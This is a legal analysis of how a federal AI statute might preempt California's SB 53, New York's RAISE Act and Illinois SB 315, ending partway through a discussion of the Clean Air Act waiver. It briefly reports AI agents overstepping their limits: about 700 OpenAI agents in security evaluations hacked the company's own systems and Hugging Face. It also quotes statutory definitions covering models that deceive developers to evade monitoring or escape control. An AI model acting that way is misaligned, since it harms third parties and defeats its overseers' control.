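# Federal Preemption and State Frontier AI Transparency Laws: Ceilings, Floors and What Would Survive

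## How federal law displaces state law: ceilings, floors and the main doctrines

California, New York and Illinois each regulate frontier developers, the companies that train the largest general-purpose AI models. Their laws differ in detail, but all require developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to state officials. Members of Congress have proposed national laws on the same subject. If Congress passes one, would developers still have to report incidents to California?

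Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. Its basis is the Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the US Constitution, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to it, whatever state law provides. A new federal statute may displace only some of the state law on its subject, so judges have to work out how much Congress meant to displace. The Supreme Court calls the purpose of Congress the "ultimate touchstone" and looks for it mainly in the statute's text (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, *Federal Preemption*, 2023).

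A preemption clause must also regulate people or companies, because Congress may not give orders to state legislatures. The Supreme Court explained in 2018 that the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 meets this requirement. Its clause is worded as an order that no state shall enact a law related to an airline's prices, routes or services, but in substance it gives airlines a federal right to do business subject only to federal limits. Courts would likewise have to be able to read a preemption clause in an AI statute as giving developers a right against state regulation.

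### Results and routes

"Ceiling" and "floor" describe a federal statute's effect on state law. Under ceiling preemption, states may not require more than federal law does on a subject, or may not regulate the subject at all. Under floor preemption, federal law sets a minimum that displaces weaker state rules but leaves stricter ones in force. "Express", "field" and "conflict" describe the legal grounds on which a judge finds preemption. An express clause can create a ceiling, as in meat inspection, or preserve a floor, as in the federal rules on gift cards. A judge can find a ceiling even where the statute's preemption clause does not cover the state rule.

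To tell the doctrines apart, suppose Congress requires a developer to report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a federal agency within 15 days. Suppose also that a state requires the developer to report the same theft to the state's emergency office within 3 days.

Under express preemption, Congress writes a clause that identifies the state laws it bars. Whether the 3-day rule survives then depends on a few words of that clause. A developer who fails to show that the clause bars the rule can still argue implied preemption, because the Supreme Court has held that an express clause does not exclude it.

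Field preemption is the most drastic kind of implied preemption. It applies when a court finds that federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that Congress left the states no room to regulate. If Congress had occupied the field of AI incident reporting, the 3-day rule would be preempted, and so would a state rule that copied the federal one word for word. Courts do not infer field preemption lightly. Adkins and colleagues note that the Supreme Court has rejected the argument that a comprehensive federal scheme is enough on its own, since Congress often legislates in detail without meaning to be the only regulator.

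Conflict preemption has two branches, and the 3-day rule fares differently under each. Under impossibility preemption, a state rule falls if nobody can obey both it and federal law. The Supreme Court's example is a federal ban on avocados with more than 7% oil and a state ban on avocados with less than 8%. A developer can obey both reporting rules by filing both reports on day 3, so the state rule survives this test. The result would change if federal law forbade the developer to disclose the theft to anyone else until the agency agreed. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the Court held that a state could not require generic drug makers to change their warning labels, because it counted a duty as impossible if a company needed the federal government's "special permission and assistance" to perform it. Two years later, the Court rejected the argument that a company could avoid the conflict by leaving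 the market, because accepting it would leave almost nothing of the doctrine.

Obstacle preemption covers state rules that a company can obey alongside federal law but that interfere with what Congress wanted to achieve. In the invented example, the answer depends on why Congress chose 15 days. If Congress meant 15 days only as an outer limit, a state can require a faster report without interfering. If it wanted to give developers time to investigate and to keep details of an unfixed security flaw from circulating in the meantime, a 3-day state rule would defeat that purpose.

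### The words that trigger express preemption

Congress tends to reuse clauses from older statutes, and courts tend to give them the same meaning in the new one. Past cases are therefore a fair guide to how courts would read an AI bill, but not a conclusive one, because much depends on the surrounding text.

"Relating to" is the broad option. The best-known example is the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), the federal statute on employee benefit plans, which displaces state laws that "relate to" such plans. The Supreme Court reads this as covering state laws with a "connection with" the plans or a "reference to" them, and the laws displaced include one that required disclosure of information about health plan benefits. Because the phrase would have no limit if read literally, the Court has held that state laws with only "tenuous, remote, or peripheral" effects survive. A few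 added words can narrow the clause greatly. A trucking statute with nearly the same text as the airline act also contained the phrase "with respect to the transportation of property", so the Court allowed a state lawsuit over the storage and disposal of a towed car.

Under a clause that preempts state requirements "in addition to or different from" federal ones, a judge compares the two and strikes whatever the state adds or changes. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Court held California's slaughterhouse rules preempted because they went beyond the federal rules, even though slaughterhouses could comply with both. But the Court has let states keep duties that match federal duties in substance, and even attach a right to damages that federal law lacks. The 3-day deadline would be preempted. It is less clear whether a 15-day report with identical content would survive if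 it goes to a state office, since a second filing is arguably an addition in itself.

Railroad law takes a middle approach. States may regulate railroad safety until a federal rule is "covering" the subject, which the Court held in 1993 requires the rule to "substantially subsume" it. In that case, federal speed limits displaced a claim that a train had gone too fast, but federal rules on level crossings did not displace a claim that a crossing had inadequate warning devices.

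"Inconsistent with" is usually the mildest preemption wording. Several federal consumer statutes preempt state laws only to the extent that they are inconsistent with federal law, and some add that a state law is not inconsistent merely because it protects consumers more. That addition makes the federal law a floor. Without it, a developer could argue that a state's 3-day deadline is inconsistent with a federal 15-day deadline.

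Adkins and colleagues do not include "expressly regulates" in their catalogue of preemption phrases, so a court would have less guidance in interpreting it. The phrase most naturally bars laws that name the subject and spares general laws that only incidentally affect it. ERISA offers a partial analogy. A Georgia statute protected benefit plans from creditors and mentioned ERISA by name, and the Supreme Court struck it down because of that mention, even though the state had meant to help. Under such wording, a statute written for frontier developers would be vulnerable, while a general law on fraud or data breaches would probably survive.

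The table applies each phrase to the invented example, assuming Congress made "incident reporting by AI developers" the subject of the clause. Each outcome is the more likely one, but none is certain.

| Wording of the clause | State report due in 3 days | State copy of the 15-day federal duty |
|---|---|---|
| "relating to" | falls | falls |
| "expressly regulates" | falls if the state law names AI developers | falls on the same condition |
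| "covering" | falls once a federal rule subsumes the subject | falls at the same point |
| "in addition to or different from" | falls | survives, with some doubt about the second filing |
| "inconsistent with" | survives if Congress protects stricter state law | survives |

What a preemption clause covers depends on its noun as well as its verb. When Congress bars state "requirements", the Court normally reads the word to include the duties that judges impose in lawsuits for damages. When Congress barred "a law or regulation" on boat safety, the Court in *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002) read the phrase to cover only statutes and regulations, and allowed an injured family to sue.

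### Savings clauses, and what *Geier* did to one

A savings clause lists state laws or remedies that the federal statute leaves in force. Some clauses protect whole categories of state law, and courts generally enforce these as written. Narrower clauses preserve existing remedies, or provide that complying with federal law does not excuse a company from liability under state law. Courts have given effect to these narrower clauses in some cases but not in others. Drafters have to account for *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co.* (2000), in which the Supreme Court held that a narrower clause did not save a state tort suit that conflicted with a federal safety standard.

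In 1992 Alexis Geier drove a 1987 Honda Accord into a tree. She was wearing her seatbelt, but the car had no airbag, and she and her parents sued Honda under District of Columbia tort law for not installing one. The federal safety standard that applied to the car required manufacturers to put a passive restraint, such as an airbag or automatic belt, in 10% of the cars they built after September 1, 1986, with the share rising each year, so Honda did not have to put an airbag in Geier's car. Congress had barred any state "safety standard" that was not identical to a federal one, but it had also provided that compliance with a federal standard "does not exempt any person from any liability under common law".

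Justice Breyer's majority opinion, in the text published by FindLaw, gives effect to both clauses and rules for Honda. The savings clause presupposes that some lawsuits survive, so the majority concluded that the express preemption clause does not reach tort claims. But it found that the savings clause does not protect a suit that actually conflicts with a federal standard, because its wording only stops a company from arguing that compliance is automatically a complete defense. The majority found such a conflict in this case. The Department of Transportation had wanted a mix of devices, introduced gradually, partly because airbags were expensive and partly because it feared a public backlash. Drivers had so disliked an earlier device, which kept the engine from starting until they buckled up, that Congress forbade the department to require it. A tort duty to install airbags in every similar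 car would have prevented both the mix and the gradual schedule.

Four justices dissented. Justice Stevens wrote that such suits would not frustrate the department's objectives "one whit," and objected that the majority had inferred a preemptive purpose from regulatory history and commentary rather than from enacted text.

So a clause that appears to protect state law may still leave it open to obstacle preemption. The *Geier* majority accepted that Congress could write a statute that tolerates such conflicts, but saw no sign that it had done so. A drafter who wants a state's 3-day reporting deadline to survive should therefore protect it from implied as well as express preemption, or state that the 15-day deadline is a floor and that states may require faster reports. *Geier* supports the second option, since the majority expected state suits to continue wherever a federal standard was only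 a floor.

Later cases have limited *Geier*. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), a federal standard again gave manufacturers a choice, this time between two types of rear seatbelt. The Supreme Court let the state claim proceed because the choice rested on fairly minor concerns about design and cost, and preserving it was not a "significant" objective. Justice Sotomayor's concurrence rejected an "overreading" of *Geier*. Some justices would go further. Justice Thomas rejects obstacle preemption altogether, and Justice Gorsuch has called for the Court to abandon reasoning from a statute's "purposes and objectives". Adkins and colleagues still considered this a minority view in 2023, but a developer whose only argument against a state AI law is that it frustrates federal goals has reason to worry about it.

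### The presumption against preemption

Since *Rice v. Santa Fe Elevator* (1947), the Supreme Court has often started from the presumption that federal law does not displace the states' traditional powers over health, safety and welfare unless that was the "clear and manifest purpose of Congress". For decades, when a preemption clause had two plausible readings, judges were supposed to choose the one that preserved state law. The Court applied the presumption unevenly, and in several major cases, including *Geier*, it did not help the states.

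*Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016) concerned a law Puerto Rico passed to restructure the debt of its public utilities, which owed more than $20 billion. The federal Bankruptcy Code bars states from running such schemes for their municipalities, and Justice Thomas held for the majority that Puerto Rico counts as a "State" for that purpose. He wrote that because the statute had an express preemption clause, the Court would "not invoke any presumption against pre-emption" and would look to the clause's plain wording.

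That is one sentence in an opinion about a definition, and lower courts have disagreed over how far it goes. Adkins and colleagues found in 2023 that the federal appeals courts for the Fifth, Eighth, Ninth and Tenth Circuits had dropped the presumption against preemption in express preemption cases, while the Third Circuit kept it for subjects that states have historically regulated. California is in the Ninth Circuit. New York and Illinois are in the Second and Seventh, which do not appear in that count. If Congress writes an express clause into an AI statute, California would therefore probably have to defend its law on the clause's text alone, without the presumption to help it in a close case. The argument for keeping the presumption is stronger in implied preemption cases, where there is no clause to interpret. Even there, a state would have to show that frontier AI falls within its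 traditional power over public safety, and developers would respond that the subject is too new to be covered by that power.

### *Monsanto v. Durnell*

The federal pesticide statute bars state labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" federal ones, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court returned to that formula in a case about a duty to warn. John Durnell had used the weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma. A Missouri jury awarded him more than $1 million because the label carried no cancer warning. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had repeatedly approved that label, having concluded that the active ingredient probably does not cause cancer.

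In *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court threw out the failure-to-warn claim by seven votes to two. Justice Kavanaugh reasoned that federal rules required Monsanto to use the label EPA had approved, so a state duty to add a warning was both in addition to and different from federal requirements. Durnell had argued that Missouri and Congress both required the same thing, adequate warnings, but Kavanaugh wrote that this made the comparison at "far too high a level of generality". The majority opinion does not mention the presumption against preemption, which was an alternative ground for the result in *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005), the Court's only earlier reading of the same clause.

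Justice Jackson dissented, joined by Justice Gorsuch. Under the statute, registration of a pesticide is only "prima facie evidence" that it meets the registration rules, and Congress had added that registration is no defense to an offense under the act. She argued that an approval that might be wrong could not amount to a binding requirement. As an example, she cited a Roundup product whose label EPA approved in 1999. EPA then fined Monsanto over the label because the product could leak on users who followed the directions.

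The law firm Dechert expects the ruling to affect non-prescription drugs, cosmetics and some foods, which are covered by similar clauses. If a federal AI statute used this wording, a state could not defend an extra reporting duty by showing that it shares Congress's aim, because judges would compare the specific obligations. The ruling also depended partly on what the federal agency reviews. The majority distinguished *Bates* because EPA had not reviewed the claims in that case about whether a pesticide worked, whereas it does review safety warnings. By the same reasoning, a federal AI law that has an agency examine and approve each developer's risk documents would displace more state law than one that only requires developers to publish them.

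The Supreme Court majority did not reach Monsanto's implied preemption argument. It also left open whether the Supremacy Clause covers agency decisions as well as statutes, which Justice Thomas, who joined the opinion, doubted in a separate concurrence. The majority noted that the preemption clause covers only labels and packaging, so a state may still ban Roundup even though it may not require a cancer warning on it. A federal AI preemption clause limited to reports and published documents could have the same odd effect, leaving a state unable to require an earlier report but free, as far as that clause goes, to restrict the model itself.

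## What the California, New York and Illinois laws require

California passed the first of the three laws, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025, and a negotiated amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027.

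The three laws share much of their text. The definitions in SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), recur almost word for word in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and federal bills have since borrowed from them. Because developers offer the same models in every state, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the result as a de facto national compliance standard.

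### Who has to comply

All three laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original run. Anyone who has trained or started to train such a model is a frontier developer. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

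Smaller frontier developers still have to publish a short report with each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the main penalty clause in each law covers only large frontier developers. A small company that concealed an incident would break all three laws, none of which provides a fine for it.

New York adds a geographical limit. Its act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests this limit may help the act withstand legal challenges. The act also exempts academic research at New York's accredited colleges and universities.

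Most of the duties refer to "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

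### Frameworks and transparency reports

A large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework, a document describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The laws list ten topics for the framework, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the resulting safeguards, the security of unreleased model weights, the use of outside assessors, and the risks of using a model inside the company. The developer must review the framework every year. It may weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

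Under all three laws, the developer chooses its own thresholds and safeguards and must then "implement" and "comply with" them. New York's wording is slightly more demanding. A developer there must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while in California and Illinois it must describe how it "approaches" each one. A regulator in New York would therefore have a better case against a framework that covers a topic in one vague sentence.

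A frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. Smaller developers need to include only basic information, such as the release date, the supported languages, the intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the role of any outside evaluators, and the other steps they took under their framework. Developers can put all of this in the system card, the technical document they already tend to publish with a model. Illinois requires the summaries in a machine-readable format.

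A developer may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

Illinois is phasing in its law. The framework and audit requirements start on January 1, 2028, a year after the rest of the act. The legislature set no later date for transparency reports or incident reports, so those requirements start in January 2027.

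### Incident reports and internal use

Four kinds of event count as a critical safety incident, and the definition is the same in all three reporting laws:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behavior, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

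The definition is narrower than it first appears. The theft of model weights is reportable in these states only if it leads to death or injury, even though the account of preemption above used it as the example of a reportable event. Only deception of the developer is reportable before any harm occurs, and that category has two qualifications.

In California, a frontier developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, which can start as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. New York's reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Illinois's go to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to tell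 an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Because a transparency report is due only when a company makes a model available to outsiders, a developer could use a powerful model internally for months without publishing anything about it. The laws partly close this gap by requiring large developers to send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A developer in California can choose another reasonable schedule and notify the state, while in New York and Illinois the state has to agree to the change.

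All three states exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from their public records laws. They will instead publish anonymized annual summaries of incidents, due from January 2027 in California, January 2028 in New York and January 2029 in Illinois.

### Audits, filings and penalties

Only Illinois requires an audit. California and New York require a developer to describe its approach to outside assessment, but not to commission any. From 2028, Illinois will require a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, under security rules the developer can set, and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied and whether its internal controls work. The developer must publish a summary and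 a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

The auditor checks whether the developer followed its own framework and met its disclosure duties, but does not have to judge whether following that framework makes the model safe enough.

New York and Illinois also require large developers to register, which California does not. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement lists the company's names, addresses and contacts, and a privately held company must also list everyone who owns 5% or more of it. New York requires renewal every two years and Illinois every year. Developers share the cost of running each state's program, and a developer that fails to file pays $1,000 a day.

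New York's office can also add reporting and publication requirements by regulation, for example on what a developer must disclose after an incident. SB 53 gives California's officials no comparable power. New York could therefore expand developers' duties without a new statute, which makes it harder to predict what a federal law would displace.

The attorney general enforces the main duties in each state. In California, the penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois set the same maximum for a first violation and raise it to $3 million for each later one.

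| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 |
| Published framework | Yes | Yes, "in detail" | Yes |
| Transparency report | Yes | Yes | Yes, with machine-readable summaries |
| Incident report goes to | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
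| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or on the developer's schedule | Every three months, or as agreed with the state | Every three months, or as agreed with the state |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Registration | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Ban on retaliation | Yes | Not in the act | Yes |
| Anonymous internal channel | Large developers | No | Large developers |
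| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Federal rules can replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting, with copies to the state | The whole act, if the federal rules include audits |
| Bar on local rules | Yes | No | Yes |

### Whistleblowers

California and Illinois prohibit developers from silencing or punishing employees who raise concerns, and separately require large developers to run an internal system for receiving those concerns anonymously. The ban on retaliation resembles ordinary employment law, while the reporting system is closer to a rule about how an AI company manages risk, so a federal preemption clause could override one but not the other.

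California's ban on retaliation protects a "covered employee", meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information shows either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated SB 53. The disclosure must go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list leaves out journalists and, more surprisingly, the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports.

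Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticized late amendments to SB 53 for narrowing who qualifies for its whistleblower protections. An engineer who trains models but has no safety role does not qualify, even if they are the first to notice a problem. SB 53 preserves California's general whistleblower statute, under which other employees can report violations of the law, but SB 53's own protections do not help such an engineer who sees a serious danger that breaks no rule.

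An employee who qualifies needs to show only that the protected disclosure contributed to the retaliation. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. A court can order a temporary halt to the retaliation that stays in place during an appeal, and can make a losing developer pay the employee's legal fees.

The Illinois General Assembly copied the ban and added the state emergency agency to the list of recipients. It also amended the state's general Whistleblower Act to forbid retaliation against any employee who in good faith discloses, or threatens to disclose, a violation of the AI law. That amendment does not list recipients, so read literally, it would protect an engineer who took evidence of a violation to a newspaper, although no court has ruled on this.

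The internal channel works the same way in both states. A covered employee can report a danger or a violation anonymously, and the developer must update that person every month on its investigation. The developer must also share the reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except for any whom the employee has accused.

New York's final text has no whistleblower provisions or audit requirement, though MultiState notes that earlier drafts included both. The act does not change existing rights, so employees in New York have to rely on the state's general employment law.

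### Clauses on federal and local law

All three laws allow a developer to meet a state duty by following federal rules. In California, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. The federal rules must be intended to address catastrophic risk, but they need not require any report to California. If a developer declares that it will follow the designated rules, complying with them counts as complying with California's incident reporting section. This option does not cover the state's requirements for frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries.

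This route also carries a risk for the developer, because breaking the federal standard then violates SB 53. Since the state can designate guidance, California's attorney general could seek penalties from a company for ignoring federal advice that no federal agency can enforce.

New York has nearly the same clause, but it also requires the developer to send the state a copy of each federal report at the time of filing. A federal law with a 15-day deadline could qualify as equivalent in California, but it would be hard to call it equivalent to New York's shorter 72-hour deadline.

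Illinois's provision on federal standards is broader than California's but has a stricter condition. To the extent that a developer meets a designated federal standard, it is treated as complying with the entire Illinois act, apparently including the whistleblower channel. But the federal standard must require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to Illinois's. If Congress enacted reporting duties without audits, developers could use them as a substitute in California but not in Illinois.

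These arrangements differ from preemption because they leave the states with control that a federal ceiling would take away. A state official decides whether the federal rules are good enough and must withdraw the designation if they no longer are. The state can also still penalize the developer.

SB 53 also provides that it "shall not apply to the extent that it is preempted by federal law". This adds very little, since the Supremacy Clause would produce the same result without it, and omitting it gives the New York and Illinois acts no extra protection. Each act's severability clause matters more, because if a federal law displaced only incident reporting, for instance, the duty to publish a framework could continue. Separately, SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body.

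SB 53 also sets a ceiling on California's own cities and counties by displacing any local rule adopted since January 1, 2025 that is "specifically related to" how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Local rules on other subjects survive, as do general rules that affect AI companies. Illinois goes further and gives the state exclusive power to regulate frontier models. New York's RAISE Act has no such clause. California and Illinois have therefore each chosen uniform rules within the state, though they would lose power if Congress imposed the same kind of uniformity nationally.

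### The record since January 2026

Only California's law has been in force long enough to have a compliance record, and most of the public information concerns one company. The major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, as the legislature acknowledged in SB 53. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with the law. In it, the company committed to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four categories: offensive cyber capabilities, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

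*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI had assigned no such tiers to its next three major releases, GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleges at least three violations. OpenAI had assessed the models under an older internal policy, its Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says does not assess loss of control. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied, and described the newer document as explaining how its existing practices fit regulatory requirements.

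The allegation looks serious under the wording of SB 53, which requires a large developer to comply with its own framework and publish summaries of its assessments under that framework, including the results. If OpenAI promised tiers and published none, it has to argue either that the older assessments fulfilled the promise or that the tiers were never a firm commitment. No court has ruled on the question, and no penalty under SB 53 has become public.

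The dispute also exposes a weakness in the design. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan and Forlini that it is "totally up to" companies to choose the rules. A company with a detailed framework therefore has more promises to break than one with a thin framework. Elon Musk's xAI shows how undemanding a threshold can be. Its risk management framework of August 2025, which predates SB 53, used an honesty benchmark called MASK to judge the risk of losing control of a model, and treated a model as acceptable for release if it was dishonest less than half the time. SB 53 requires a developer to describe its thresholds and keep to them, but it doesn't let the attorney general reject a threshold for being too lenient.

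California officials have not yet decided how much they will expect of developers. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) list the level of detail in frameworks and the way the state sorts incident information among the choices that will shape the law for years. They defend the law's basic approach as a way to gather evidence about AI risks before legislators commit to stricter rules.

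Incident reporting had its first major test in July 2026. About 700 OpenAI agents, running in security evaluations without human direction, compromised the company's own systems and then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI tools and data. California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

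The definitions make that position understandable. The first three categories require physical injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The category for deceptive models comes closest, but a developer could cite its exception for tests designed to provoke the behavior. That exception may not apply, since a test of hacking ability is not obviously a test of whether a model will deceive its developer. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their faster deadlines would have made no difference. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* also warns that the state laws may be ill-equipped for similar events.

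California has apparently published no count of the incidents that developers have reported, so people outside government can't tell how many there have been, if any. The first official summary is due from January 2027, as is a separate summary by the attorney general of whistleblower reports.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office opened an investigation into OpenAI over the hack in September, and CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reported a subpoena. On November 16 Bonta sued in San Francisco Superior Court, seeking civil penalties and changes to the company's practices. *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the suit alleges OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment and violated the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unfair, unlawful and fraudulent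 business practices in general. A federal law that preempts only AI-specific statutes might still allow that kind of suit.

The hack has also increased pressure for a stronger law, including from OpenAI, which asked California in August to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the broader SB 1047, said Governor Newsom should have accepted SB 1047 instead of vetoing it in 2024. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans that revived parts of SB 1047 (LAist, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

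The resulting recommendations appeared on November 18. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) proposes that the state set baseline standards itself, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, widen incident reporting, and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown. The state could also cap the use of AI to design its successors. Newsom has already signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent verification organizations to assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. If the legislature adopts the recommendations, California will regulate how developers build and run their models as well as what they disclose. A federal clause that preempts only disclosure rules would then leave much of the new law in place.

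## Car emissions: a national ceiling with an exception for California

California became the first state to limit pollution from cars in the early 1960s, when Los Angeles had a growing smog problem. According to Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, carmakers opposed the limits, lost, and then argued that California was a special case that other states had no need to follow. They asked for national standards only when New York, Pennsylvania and other states began to consider their own rules. Congress authorized federal emission standards in 1965. In 1967, after a long fight over preemption, it overrode state rules for new cars but left California a way to keep its own.

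### How the exception works

Section 209(a) of the Clean Air Act sets the ceiling by forbidding states and local governments from adopting or enforcing "any standard relating to the control of emissions from new motor vehicles". It also bars them from requiring a new car to pass an emissions inspection before its first sale. "Relating to" is broad, but the clause applies only to a "standard" and only to "new" vehicles, and much of the litigation has been about those two words.

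Section 209(b) makes an exception for one state without naming it. EPA must waive the ban for any state that had adopted emission standards before March 30, 1966, not counting standards for crankcase fumes, and California was the only one. California first determines that its standards are protective enough and then applies to EPA, which takes public comment. EPA can refuse only if it finds at least one of these:

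- California's determination that its standards are protective enough is arbitrary and capricious;
- California does not need the standards "to meet compelling and extraordinary conditions";
- the standards are inconsistent with section 202(a), which governs EPA's own car standards and requires, among other things, enough time for manufacturers to develop the technology at an acceptable cost.

Courts have read the grounds for denying a waiver narrowly. In 1979 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reviewed a waiver for California rules limiting the maintenance a manufacturer could require in a new car's written instructions. Judge MacKinnon wrote that EPA had to grant a waiver unless it made one of the listed findings, and the court put the burden of proof on the waiver's opponents. California has usually obtained the waivers it requested. The Congressional Research Service's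 *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* (2025) counts more than 100.

In 1977 Congress relaxed the test of how protective California's standards must be. The earlier text had assumed that they would be stricter than the federal ones, but since then they have only had to be at least as protective "in the aggregate". California can therefore get a waiver even if some of its standards are weaker than their federal counterparts, as the D.C. Circuit explained in *Ford Motor Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1979). Congress made the change because California wanted deep cuts in nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, and with the engines of the time those cuts made it harder to reduce carbon monoxide. Under the new test California could accept more carbon monoxide in exchange for less smog.

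A car that meets California's standards under a waiver also counts as meeting the federal ones, so manufacturers don't have to satisfy both. In *Ford*, the court held that manufacturers could not sell such a car in other states if it exceeded a federal limit.

An aggregate test would suit AI laws, whose duties don't match up one by one. Suppose Congress required developers to report incidents within 72 hours but did not require independent testing. California's 15-day deadline would fail an item-by-item comparison, but the state could keep it under an aggregate test if it adopted the independent testing proposed in the governor's November 2026 recommendations. However, there is no common unit for weighing 12 days of delay against a round of testing. Under the Clean Air Act, California does the weighing itself, and EPA reviews only whether the result is arbitrary.

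Other states can follow either California's or EPA's standards for new cars, but they can't write their own. Under section 177, which Congress added in 1977, a state with an approved plan for its polluted areas may adopt new-car standards if they are identical to California standards that have a waiver and if both states adopt them at least two years before the model year begins. Congress later barred states that adopt California's standards from doing anything that would in effect create a "third vehicle", meaning a car different from the one certified in California.

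The Second Circuit applied the requirement strictly in *American Automobile Manufacturers Association v. Cahill* (1998). California had dropped its sales quotas for electric cars for the model years up to 2002, and New York tried to keep its copy of them. The court held New York's quota preempted because California no longer had a matching one. A state that relies on section 177 therefore lets California officials, whom its own voters cannot remove, decide part of its policy.

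California asked EPA for a waiver to regulate greenhouse gases from cars, and 14 states and the District of Columbia adopted California's rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *California’s Waiver Request Under the Clean Air Act to Control Greenhouse Gases*.

### Fuel economy, where California has no exception

That request faced a second federal ceiling. In 1975, after the Arab oil embargo, Congress created national fuel economy standards and barred states from adopting any law "related to fuel economy standards" for the cars those standards cover. The Department of Transportation sets the standards through the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and neither agency can exempt California from this ban.

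For almost 30 years the overlap caused little trouble, because California was mainly regulating smog. In 2004 it adopted limits on greenhouse gases. Burning a gallon of gasoline releases a nearly fixed amount of carbon dioxide, so a limit on carbon dioxide per mile comes close to a limit on gasoline per mile. Carmakers argued that California was in effect regulating fuel economy.

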